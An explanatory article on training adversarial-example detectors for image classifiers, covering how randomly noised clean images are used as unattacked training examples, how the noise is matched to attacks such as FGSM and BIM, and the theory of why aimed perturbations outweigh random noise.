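# Randomly noised clean images as unattacked examples in training adversarial-example detectors

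## Adversarial-example detectors and the problem of the noisy image

An adversarial-example detector tests whether someone has altered an input to fool a machine-learning classifier. Researchers usually train detectors for image classifiers on labelled examples of attacked and unattacked images. Many also add random noise to clean images and include these among the unattacked examples. This is meant to keep the detector from treating every disturbed image as an attack, since cameras, compression and poor transmission routinely disturb images without any attack.

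### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. In most research on detectors, the input is an image and the classifier is a neural network, which passes the pixel values through layers of simple computing units whose outputs are called activations. The last layer gives each label a score, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. Studies often use the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street).

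An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change, so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person would not. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that a non-random perturbation too faint to see could change a network's prediction arbitrarily. They had expected a good image classifier to withstand small perturbations, because a small change cannot turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) that classifiers misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

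Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to explain why an attack has more effect than random noise of the same size. If a unit multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε can raise every pixel with a positive weight and lower every pixel with a negative one. Every change then increases the sum, which rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Random noise with a mean of zero raises the sum at some pixels and lowers it at others, so its expected effect is zero. For a 784-pixel MNIST image and weights of equal size, the attack would move the sum by 784εm, while random changes of plus or minus ε would typically move it by about 28εm, because the typical total of random changes grows only with the square root of the number of pixels.

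The same researchers tested whether training on noisy images helps a classifier resist attacks. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of attacked MNIST digits. Networks of the same kind still misclassified 86.2% after training on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel, but only 17.9% after training on attacked digits. On this evidence, a classifier's tolerance of random noise is almost unrelated to its tolerance of attacks.

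### The attacks that recur

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with one of three norms, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines for pixel values between 0 and 1. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel. The L2 norm, the usual measure in work on noisy images, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing one pixel from black to white gives an L2 norm of 1, and so does changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each.

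Most experiments on detectors draw on the following five attacks.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes the gradient of the classifier's loss (its measure of error) with respect to the pixels and shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss.
- BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size and clips the result so that no pixel ends up more than ε from where it began. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, use two versions. BIM-A stops at the first misclassification, just over the decision boundary (the border between inputs that receive one label and inputs that receive another), and BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps that carries the image well past it. On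 CIFAR-10 the average L2 norm was 0.48 for BIM-A and 2.14 for BIM-B.
- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes only the few pixels with the most influence on the prediction until the classifier gives a wrong label of the attacker's choosing. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, reached the chosen label 97.1% of the time on MNIST while altering 4.02% of the pixels on average.
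- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the perturbation that minimises a sum of two terms, its own size and a penalty that stays positive until the classifier outputs the attacker's target label. It comes in L0, L2 and L∞ versions.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes repeated steps as BIM does but starts from a random point in the allowed range around the image and projects each step back into that range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better.

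### Detectors and their scores

A detector is a separate test that labels an input as attacked or unattacked, usually from features of the classifier's activations. Attacked inputs are the positive class and unattacked inputs are the negative class. Most detectors output a score, and the operator flags every input whose score passes a threshold.

Suppose a detector gives three attacked images the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four clean images the scores 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three attacks and wrongly flags one of the four clean images, so its false-positive rate (the share of unattacked inputs it flags) is 25%. Unlike that rate, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn attacked input scores higher than a randomly drawn unattacked one. The attacked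 image scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs here, all but 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many papers report it as a percentage.

Both figures depend on which images are in the negative class. If we add four clean images with random noise to the example, and the same detector scores them 0.85, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.35, it flags four of the eight unattacked images. Its false-positive rate is then 50%, and its AUC falls to 19/24, or about 0.79. An evaluation on only clean and attacked images would not have revealed this weakness.

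### The confound

An attacked image has been perturbed, and the perturbation points in a direction that harms the classifier. If the training set contains only clean images and successful attacks, these two properties always occur together, so a detector can reach high accuracy by learning only the easier one. A fine speckle over the whole image may well be easier to learn than the relation between that speckle and the classifier's decision boundary. The speckle would then be a shortcut, a feature that separates the classes in the training set but is unrelated to the property the detector is supposed to find.

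Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a detector only on original and attacked images. They froze the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 91.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and attached the detector, a small second network, to one of its intermediate layers. They then produced an attacked version of every training image. The training and test sets each contained equal numbers of originals, labelled zero, and attacked versions, labelled one.

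People could see no difference between the original and attacked images at any of the settings. The detector, which would have scored 50% by guessing, was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for attacks that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%.

Metzen and colleagues suggest that a detector could recognise inputs that have moved slightly off the region of ordinary images towards a nearby class boundary. But a detector that responded to any fine disturbance, whatever its direction, could have produced similar accuracies, since every image labelled as unattacked was also undisturbed. The labelling also favoured detecting disturbance, because Metzen and colleagues attacked every image and counted every result as a positive, including failed attacks. At one setting, the classifier still read nearly 30%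 of the attacked images correctly, and the detector gained accuracy by flagging those too.

Their tests of how well a detector carries over to new conditions do not show whether it responds to the harmful direction of a perturbation or only to its size. Detectors trained on weak perturbations worked reasonably well on stronger ones from the same attack, while detectors trained on strong perturbations did poorly on weak ones. A detector that responds to the amount of disturbance would probably behave this way. But such a detector should also carry over from one attack to another, and the results there were mixed. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, a detector trained on FGSM was right 89% of the time on new FGSM images but only 61% of the time on images from the L2 version of DeepFool. Some of the drop may be due to fainter perturbations, since DeepFool searches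 for the smallest step across the nearest class boundary.

A more direct check would have been to run the detector on clean images with random noise added and count how many it flagged. Feinman and colleagues noted in the same year that the technique's robustness to random noise "is not currently known".

### Why researchers label noisy images unattacked

Feinman and colleagues included noisy images in the negative class when they evaluated their detector. They scaled the noise to the size of each attack's perturbation and reported overall AUCs of 85% to 93%. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) trained their detector on the same three groups of images (clean, noisy and adversarial), and it outperformed Feinman and colleagues' features in their comparison. They reasoned that networks should be robust to random noise in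 their input, so a detector should not identify a noisy input as an attack. A clean image that has random noise added and is placed in the negative class for this reason is called a noisy negative.

A detector trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images can classify them all correctly by flagging any image that has been disturbed. If the same number of randomly noised clean images is added as unattacked examples, a detector using this rule misclassifies all of them, and its accuracy falls to two thirds. To do better, it has to find something that attacked images have and noised ones lack.

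Defenders also use noise at test time, adding it to an incoming image and observing how the model's prediction or features change. *FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, adds random noise at two strengths to each image given to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It then classifies the image as attacked or unattacked based on the difference between the two feature shifts, and does not use the noisy images as labelled training examples.

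The rationale for using noisy images as negatives rests partly on how classifiers should behave and partly on how they do behave, which Feinman and colleagues measured. The table gives their classifiers' accuracy on clean, noisy and attacked images, with accuracy on attacked images shown as a range across FGSM, BIM-A, BIM-B, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner.

| Images | Clean | Random noise | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
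| MNIST | 98.7% | 97.2% | 0.0–5.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.6% | 79.2% | 0.2–7.0% |
| SVHN | 92.2% | 79.2% | 0.0–3.3% |

Random noise does far less damage than an attack of comparable size, which supports treating the two differently. But it still lowered the classifier's accuracy on SVHN by 13 percentage points. A noisy house number that the classifier gets wrong is not an adversarial example, because nobody chose the noise to cause the error, so it is grouped with the clean images in the training set. The classifier's answer is still wrong, though, and an operator who wanted warning of any likely error would group the image with the adversarial examples instead.

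## How a training set with noisy negatives is built

Ma and colleagues wrote out an algorithm for building a training set with noisy negatives and credited the method to Feinman and colleagues. Several later groups have used it with changes, some of which alter what a detector can learn. The researcher takes six steps:

1. Run the classifier on clean images and keep those that it labels correctly.
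2. Attack each of these images.
3. Make one copy of each image with random noise, scaled to the size of the attack's perturbation.
4. Pass all three versions through the classifier and compute features from its activations.
5. Label the clean and noisy versions 0 and the attacked version 1.
6. Train a simple classifier on the features and labels. This is the detector.

Each image that passes the first step contributes one positive and two negative examples. Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 84.56% of the 10,000 test images correctly, so about 8,456 images went on to the second step, enough for about 25,400 examples.

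### From clean images to labelled features

Feinman and colleagues justify the first step by noting that an attacker has no reason to alter an image that the classifier already gets wrong. The step also leaves the negative class without any clean images that the classifier misclassifies, although a detector will receive such images in use (about 15% of the clean images in the CIFAR-10 example).

Ma and colleagues took their images from the classifier's test set, which the classifier had not trained on. They assigned 80% of the images to the detector's training set and 20% to its test set before making any copies, so all three versions of an image stayed in the same set. If they had split the finished set at random, they would have tested the detector on noisy copies of images it had already seen clean. The proportions vary between studies. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution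 Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses only 10% of the test images to train the detector and evaluates it on the rest.

Ma and colleagues' algorithm has no step for removing attacks that fail. Strong attacks, such as those Feinman and colleagues used, rarely fail. But *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) describes a classifier on which many attacks fail, and argues that labeling these failures as attacked adds noise to the detector's training. Noisy negatives make this problem worse, because a failed attack and a noisy copy get opposite labels even though both are disturbed images that the classifier gets right.

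The features in the fourth step are a short list of numbers computed from each image. Feinman and colleagues used two, a density estimate and an uncertainty estimate. The density estimate measures how close the image's activations in the last hidden layer are to those of training images with the predicted label. It sums exp(−d²/b²) over those training images, where d is the distance between the image's activations and the training image's, and b is a fixed bandwidth. For the uncertainty estimate, they ran the classifier 50 times on the image, each time with a random selection of units switched off, and measured how much the output varied.

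Ma and colleagues instead computed one number per layer, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many dimensions the data seem to fill around the image. The estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from the image's activations to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of 100 clean images:

LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k)]

Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a LID of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. The second LID is higher because its neighbours lie closer to the outer edge of the neighbourhood, where most of the volume is in a high-dimensional space. Ma and colleagues used 20 or 30 neighbours. In the algorithm as they wrote it, the batch for a noisy or attacked copy includes the original image, so each copy has one close neighbour that it would not have when the detector is in use.

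In *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients* (2020), Ma, Wu and colleagues, a separate group led by a different Ma, described the distribution of activations in each layer with 16 numbers. These numbers depend on the shape of the distribution and stay the same if every activation doubles.

Noisy images get the same label as clean ones, but papers name the classes differently. *Learning to Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) labels clean and noisy images 0 and attacked images 1, and describes the noisy images as a "data augmentation trick". *Interpretable BoW Networks* and *A Simple Unified Framework* call the unattacked images positive and the attacked ones negative, the reverse of the usual convention. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that compares eight detectors, recommends adding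 noisy images labelled as originals to the training set of one of them.

For the last step, Ma and colleagues used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Ma, Wu and colleagues used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Mao and colleagues trained a small neural network on each image's nearest neighbours.

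### Matching the noise to the attack

If the noise were much weaker than the attack, a detector could separate noisy images from attacked ones by the amount of disturbance alone. To avoid this, Feinman and colleagues matched the noise to the attack in one of two ways. For FGSM and BIM, they added Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) to every pixel, scaled so that its mean L2 norm equalled that of the attack. JSMA and the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack push a limited number of pixels to their minimum or maximum value, so for these they counted the pixels the attack had changed and flipped the same number at random.

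Ma and colleagues' algorithm makes the noise on each copy the same size as the perturbation on its attacked counterpart, whereas Feinman and colleagues matched only the averages. Ma and colleagues also limited random pixel changes to JSMA and used Gaussian noise for every other attack, including Carlini-Wagner. Gaussian noise is a sensible choice for the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, which is not restricted to changing a few pixels.

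Their rule for JSMA sets each chosen pixel to its minimum or maximum value at random. On MNIST, this can leave pixels unchanged, because a black pixel set to the minimum stays black. In an image with only black and white pixels, about half of the chosen pixels would not change, so the noisy copy would differ from the original in about half as many pixels as the attacked copy does.

The standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, σ, can be calculated from the attack's mean L2 norm. If each of n values receives independent noise, the expected sum of the squared changes is nσ², so the L2 norm of the noise is close to σ√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4. Feinman and colleagues report a mean L2 norm of 2.74 for FGSM on CIFAR-10, which gives σ = 2.74/55.4 = 0.049. This is a typical change of about 13 levels on the usual scale of 256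 brightness levels.

The same calculation gives too low a σ for MNIST. An MNIST image has 784 values and the mean norm for FGSM was 6.22, which suggests σ = 6.22/√784 = 0.222. But *When Not to Classify* (2017) notes that many MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1 removes negative noise from black pixels and positive noise from white ones. The noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, so clipping removes about half of the squared noise on these pixels.

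If every pixel were black or white, the norm would therefore be σ√(784/2), or 19.8σ, so σ would have to be 6.22/19.8 = 0.314. Grey pixels lose less noise to clipping, so the right value is probably slightly lower, around 0.31. A researcher who used 0.222 and then clipped the images would get noisy copies with a norm of about 4.4, almost 30% below the attack's.

The table applies this arithmetic to the mean L2 norms Feinman and colleagues report for the three attacks they matched with Gaussian noise.

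| σ needed to match the attack | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ignoring clipping | 0.222 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| MNIST, if clipping removes half of the squared noise | 0.314 | 0.132 | 0.271 |
| CIFAR-10, ignoring clipping | 0.049 | 0.009 | 0.039 |
| SVHN, ignoring clipping | 0.128 | 0.015 | 0.118 |

Clipping should matter much less for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, because noise this weak rarely pushes a pixel out of range unless the pixel is already within about 0.1 of black or white. On MNIST, clipping also means that noise can only make a black pixel brighter, by 0.4σ on average, so at σ = 0.314 the black background of a digit brightens by about an eighth of the full range.

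Other researchers have matched different quantities. For FGSM, *When Not to Classify* gives the noise the same mean and variance as the attack's pixel changes, and *NoiseCAM* (2023) follows a similar rule for attacks on ImageNet photographs. Matching both also fixes the expected L2 norm, since the average squared change equals the variance plus the square of the mean. *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbation* (2018) draws the size of the noise from the distribution of the attack's norms, so the noisy and attacked sets have the same spread of sizes even though individual images aren't paired. Its authors tried seven kinds of noise and chose the one that most visibly affected their features, presumably the hardest test for the detector.

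Some papers describe the noise too loosely for readers to reproduce it. Mao and colleagues say only that it is random and Gaussian. Ma, Wu and colleagues set σ at a "similar level" to the L2 norm of the attack's perturbations. Setting σ equal to that norm would make the noise on CIFAR-10 about 55 times too large, because σ measures the change to a single value, while the norm measures the change to the whole image.

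The choice between average and per-image matching matters most when an attack's perturbations vary in size. Gaussian noise over thousands of values has an almost constant norm. At σ = 0.049 on CIFAR-10, the norm varies between copies by only about 0.035 around its mean of 2.74. The norm of FGSM's uniform shifts hardly varies either, but BIM-A stops at the first misclassification, so its perturbations are larger on some images than on others.

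Suppose that BIM-A produces perturbations with norms of 0.2 and 0.8 on two images. Average matching gives both noisy copies a norm of about 0.5, so a detector could pick out the attacked images by their unusually small or large disturbance. Per-image matching removes that cue by giving the copies norms of 0.2 and 0.8, but a detector might still exploit other differences. For example, an FGSM perturbation that changes every value by 0.049 has the same L2 norm as the matching Gaussian noise, but the largest change in the noise would typically exceed 0.17.

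### Noisy images that the classifier gets wrong

Random noise sometimes changes the classifier's prediction, and the researcher has to decide whether to keep those noisy copies. Feinman and colleagues do not mention removing any. They report 79.2% accuracy on noisy SVHN images. If that figure covers only images that were classified correctly when clean, the classifier misclassified about one in five noisy negatives. If it covers the whole test set, where accuracy without noise was 92.2%, the classifier misclassified at least 14% of the noisy negatives.

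The paper also gives 79.2% for noisy CIFAR-10 images, but this figure is less reliable. It may be a copying error, since the FGSM perturbations that the noise had to match were much larger on SVHN. The paper also gives only one accuracy on noisy images per dataset, although Feinman and colleagues made a separate noisy set for each attack. On SVHN, the noise matching FGSM is more than eight times as strong as the noise matching BIM-A, so the classifier would surely have done better on the weaker noise.

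Two later groups removed the noisy copies that the classifier mislabelled. Ma, Wu and colleagues kept an image only if the classifier labelled both the clean version and the noisy copy correctly, because they wanted to stop the detector from flagging noisy images that the classifier could still label correctly. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, also required the classifier to label each noisy copy correctly.

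The counts that Ma, Wu and colleagues report show that their filter removed few images. Their CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 8,237 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and 8,175 of those remained after the check on the noisy copies, a loss of 62 images, or less than 1%. On SVHN, 23,862 of about 24,106 remained, and on a small subset of ImageNet, 785 of 800. Their noise must have been mild, far weaker than their matching rule would imply if read literally.

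With stronger noise, filtering out misclassified noisy copies would change what the detector has to learn. Craighero and colleagues treat the attacked images in their set as misclassified by definition and the unattacked ones as correctly classified. A detector could then get every example right by working out whether the classifier had made a mistake, whatever the cause. The first step of the procedure has already removed the misclassified clean images, so noisy copies are the only unattacked examples that the classifier could still get wrong. Keeping the misclassified copies forces the detector to distinguish attacks from other errors, while a detector trained without them may flag any likely error.

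*When Not to Classify* avoids much of the problem by retraining the classifier on noisy images. This required new attacks, because the old ones might not fool the retrained classifier. The paper retrains only for MNIST, on the grounds that the colour photographs in CIFAR-10 are already noisy. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) also uses the filter in evaluation, measuring false alarms only on noise that leaves the classifier's predicted label unchanged.

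### The ratio of clean, noisy and attacked images

Ma and colleagues; Ma, Wu and colleagues; and Craighero and colleagues all use one noisy and one attacked copy of each clean image, a ratio of 1:1:1. The clean and noisy images are both negatives and make up two thirds of the examples, so a detector that never flags anything is right 66.7% of the time. Ma, Wu and colleagues report the same accuracy for the detector from *A Simple Unified Framework* against all four of their attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Its AUC was close to 0.5 in each case, so it had apparently learned to classify every image as unattacked.

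A detector that flags every disturbed image has the same accuracy but a higher AUC. It scores every attacked image above every clean one and the same as every noisy one. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.75. On a set with this ratio, 0.75 is a better baseline than 0.5 for judging whether a detector has learned anything about attacks beyond the disturbance.

When half the negatives are clean images and half are noisy ones, the overall AUC is the average of the AUC against clean images and the AUC against noisy ones. A detector that scores 0.98 against clean images and 0.70 against noisy ones therefore has the same overall AUC, 0.84, as a detector that scores 0.84 against both, even though the first is much worse at telling attacks from noise.

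Other ratios of noisy to clean images change how much weight each kind gets. Feinman and colleagues made one noisy set for each attack, then merged the sets to calculate an overall AUC. They do not say how many clean images went into the merged set. If each clean image appeared only once, noisy images would outnumber clean ones by five to one, and the AUC against noisy images would get five sixths of the weight in the overall AUC. *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbation* added only 100 noisy images before retraining its detector.

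### What Feinman and colleagues trained on

Feinman and colleagues describe their training procedure differently from the later researchers who cite it. They included noisy images in the negative class when they tested the detector, but they describe the labelled training set for the logistic regression as the features of "the original and adversarial samples" and don't mention noisy ones. Ma and colleagues, however, say that their three-part training set replicates Feinman and colleagues' method, and Mao and colleagues trace the use of noisy images as negative training examples partly to the same paper. It is unclear from Feinman and colleagues' paper whether the later researchers misread it or it omits a step.

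The published AUCs are stronger evidence for the detector's two features if its training set contained no noisy images, because the features then separated attacks from random noise without any examples of the difference. If the training set did contain noisy images, the AUCs show only that a detector can learn the difference from matched examples. A logistic regression on two features has little room to overfit to one kind of noise, so not knowing which is the case matters less here than it would for Ma and colleagues' detector, which uses 26 features on CIFAR-10.

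## Theory: what random noise can and cannot teach a detector

When random noise is matched in size to an attack, a detector has to separate the two by some other property, mainly direction. An attack pushes an image towards the classifier's decision boundary, while random noise moves an image with thousands of pixel values almost entirely parallel to that boundary.

### Why noise and attacks of equal size have such different effects

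A linear classifier with two labels computes w·x + b for an image x, where w holds one weight per pixel value and b is a constant, and picks the label by the sign of the result. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that adding a perturbation η to the image changes the result by w·η. This equals ‖w‖‖η‖cos θ, where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm and θ is the angle between the perturbation and the weights. For a given norm, an attacker changes the result most by pointing the perturbation in the same direction as the weights or the opposite one, so that the cosine is 1 or −1.

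In a space of d pixel values, we can choose d perpendicular axes so that one lies along w, the direction of an aimed perturbation. The squared cosines of the angles between the noise and these axes always add up to 1. Random noise favours no axis, so each squared cosine averages 1/d, and the typical cosine is about 1/√d. Noise therefore moves the output only about 1/√d as far as an aimed perturbation of the same norm.

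Feinman and colleagues reported a mean FGSM perturbation norm of 2.74 on CIFAR-10. A perturbation of that norm pointing straight at the boundary moves the image 2.74 towards it. Random noise with the same norm typically moves the image towards the boundary or away from it by 2.74/√d, which is about 0.05 because √d is about 55.4. FGSM moves the image somewhat less than 2.74 because it changes every pixel value by the same amount, whatever its weight. If the weights follow a normal distribution, FGSM moves the image about 80% as far, or 2.2, which is 44 times as far as the noise does.

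With Gaussian noise, the movement along w also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.049. The noise has a 1% chance of crossing a boundary 0.115 away, but practically no chance of crossing one 0.48 away (the mean norm of BIM-A perturbations on CIFAR-10), because that is almost ten standard deviations.

### From linear classifiers to neural networks

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved the √d ratio for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to curved boundaries and to perturbations that are partly random and partly aimed. In this setup, the attacker chooses the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, so m = 1 is pure noise and m = d is an unrestricted attack. The norm needed to change the label is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary.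 An attacker who controls only 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as large as the smallest unrestricted attack, but this larger perturbation may still be too faint to see.

The proof requires a smooth boundary with little curvature. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature, κ, by fitting the largest possible ball against the boundary on each side and taking the inverse of the smallest radius found anywhere along it. For a boundary between two classes at distance r from the image, they require

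κr ≤ 0.2m / (ζd),

where ζ depends on m and on how certain the result has to be. The condition is very strict for pure noise. To guarantee the result with a probability of 80%, ζ has to be about 1,087, so on CIFAR-10 the balls would need a radius about 17 million times the distance to the boundary. The guaranteed range is also wide, from 0.27 to 48 times √d·r. The upper end is high because a random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary. The lower end is more relevant to noisy negatives: on CIFAR-10, the noise would need to be at least 15 times as large as the distance to the boundary.

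Real networks fit the formula better than this strict condition suggests. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on random subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions, and the average norm needed was within 10% of √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. However, 1% is still about 31 dimensions on CIFAR-10, so these averages do not cover pure noise.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, replaced the curvature condition with a requirement that the nearby boundary fit between two parallel planes. For most of the other kinds of noise they covered, the ratio stays close to √d, but it falls if the noise is concentrated in directions that matter to the classifier. If Gaussian noise is spread evenly over only 100 directions, including the harmful one, the ratio is 10 instead of 55, so patterned noise can do more damage than independent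 pixel noise of the same norm.

There is some evidence against the linear picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are significantly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, and concluded that this falsifies the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. This finding does not refute Fawzi and colleagues, whose condition concerns the shape of the boundary, not the linearity of the scores on either side. But it means that 0.05 and 2.74 are only estimates for a real network.

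Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured the gap directly in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. For each image they attacked successfully, they drew 2,000 random perturbations with norms up to a fixed multiple of the norm of the smallest successful perturbation they had found. The table gives the share of test images for which at least one random perturbation changed the label. The first three rows are medians over two-class networks, and the last is for a 1,000-class network.

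| Test images | Pixel values | Up to 2 times the attack | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 150,528 | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |

Noise close to the attack's size almost never changed a label, even with 2,000 attempts per image, but noise ten times as large changed far more labels than expected from a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10, the chance that any of the 2,000 attempts would cross a flat boundary at the measured distance is about 3 in 100,000, but the observed rate was 40.57%. The boundaries may curve towards the images, or the attack may have missed closer parts of the boundaries. If the true distance were half the measured one, a flat boundary would explain the result.

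Sutton and colleagues also proved that the gap requires a margin between typical images and the boundary. If that margin shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, random noise causes errors at a constant rate.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, compared two kinds of noise of similar strength. One was Gaussian, and the other used values drawn from the attack's pixel changes without regard to their positions. Clean images were very stable under Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, the second kind changed more labels than the first, so random perturbations with the same norm can still differ in how many labels they change.

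### The ideal detector with and without noisy negatives

Suppose that a training set has equal numbers of clean and attacked images. For any set of feature values x, let p_clean(x) and p_adv(x) be the densities of clean and attacked images at x, which measure how common x is in each group. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an example with these features is attacked is

p_adv(x) / (p_adv(x) + p_clean(x)).

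No other score based on the same features has a higher AUC on images drawn from the same two groups. Detectors such as logistic regression try to approximate this probability. If the researcher adds an equally large group of noisy negatives, the ideal score becomes

p_adv(x) / (p_adv(x) + p_clean(x) + p_noise(x)).

A detector might use only one feature, the size of the disturbance. If this size is 0 for every clean image and 2.74 for every attacked or noisy one, the ideal score at 2.74 is 1/(1 + 0) = 1 when training without noisy negatives and 1/(1 + 0 + 1) = 1/2 when training with them. The detector can still use size to separate disturbed images from clean ones, but not to separate attacks from noise.

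Suppose the feature is the distance moved towards the boundary. In the linear example, a perfectly aimed attack moves the image 2.74, more than 50 standard deviations farther than the noise moves it. The noise density there is practically zero, so the ideal score is 1 with or without noisy negatives. Training with noisy negatives therefore still rewards the detector for detecting a perturbation's direction, but no longer for detecting its size.

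Most real features fall between these two extremes. For example, suppose two feature values both have a density of 0.9 for attacked images and 0.1 for clean ones. Without noisy negatives, both get a score of 0.9. If the noise density is 0.6 at the first value and 0.05 at the second, the scores become 0.56 and 0.86, so the second value becomes stronger evidence of an attack than the first.

Training with noisy negatives also penalizes a detector for flagging any image unlike ordinary ones. *PixelDefend* (2017) used a model that estimates how probable an image is, and set a probability cut-off. Only 175 of 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images fell below it, but 9,874 did after random perturbation. Feinman and colleagues based their features on the idea that attacked images lie away from ordinary data, but noisy images do too, so a detector has to find something more specific to attacks.

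The formulas do not guarantee that a detector can distinguish attacked images from noisy ones. It receives only the final image, so it cannot measure how far an attacker moved the original. If an attack pushes a picture of a cat 2.74 towards the "dog" side, the result may have the same position along that direction as an ordinary picture of a dog. The detector then needs other evidence, such as early-layer activations that still resemble those for cats. If the features contain no such evidence, p_adv and p_noise overlap, and training on more noisy negatives will not separate them.

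### Images that the noise does not cover

The extra term in the second formula matters only where p_noise is well above zero, and matched Gaussian noise covers a very thin region because its norm hardly varies. On CIFAR-10, halving the noise that matches FGSM would move the noisy copies 1.37 closer to the original image, which is about 39 standard deviations of the full-strength noise's norm. In raw pixel space, then, adding noisy negatives at one strength does not change the ideal score for images noised at the other.

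Blurred and compressed images may have features that are rare in all three training groups. Every term in the formula is then close to zero, so the training data hardly constrain the score, and the detector's output depends on how its learning algorithm extrapolates. The same is true of an attack left out of training, because p_adv describes only the attacks in the training set. Features that change smoothly with noise strength probably help a detector handle strengths near those it was trained on, but there is less reason to expect them to help with blur, which removes fine detail instead of adding it.

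Training a classifier on noisy images can make it more accurate on some kinds of corrupted images and less accurate on others. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.1. Compared with training without noise, this raised accuracy from 62.8% to 91.1% on speckled images and from 77.2% to 90.0% on JPEG-compressed ones, but lowered it from 92.2% to 58.9% on images with altered contrast.

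Combining two familiar disturbances can also reduce accuracy. An ImageNet classifier that Ford and colleagues trained on noise classified 57% of severely noisy photographs correctly, but only 10% after those photographs were JPEG-compressed. A detector may generalise differently from a classifier, but these results are a reason to test it on each kind of disturbance it will encounter.

### Unattacked by origin, harmful by effect

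When a classifier mislabels a noisy copy of a clean image, the copy resembles an adversarial example in its effect, even though no one attacked it. Training sets that use noisy images as negatives still label it unattacked because of how it was made, which assumes that errors under noise and successful attacks are different in kind.

Ford and colleagues argue that they are the same phenomenon. If a classifier with a flat boundary misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the nearest error must lie at a distance of

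−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share μ of the values fall. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies an error only 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, the noise itself has a norm of about 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. A small error rate under noise is therefore enough to imply that a much smaller adversarial perturbation exists.

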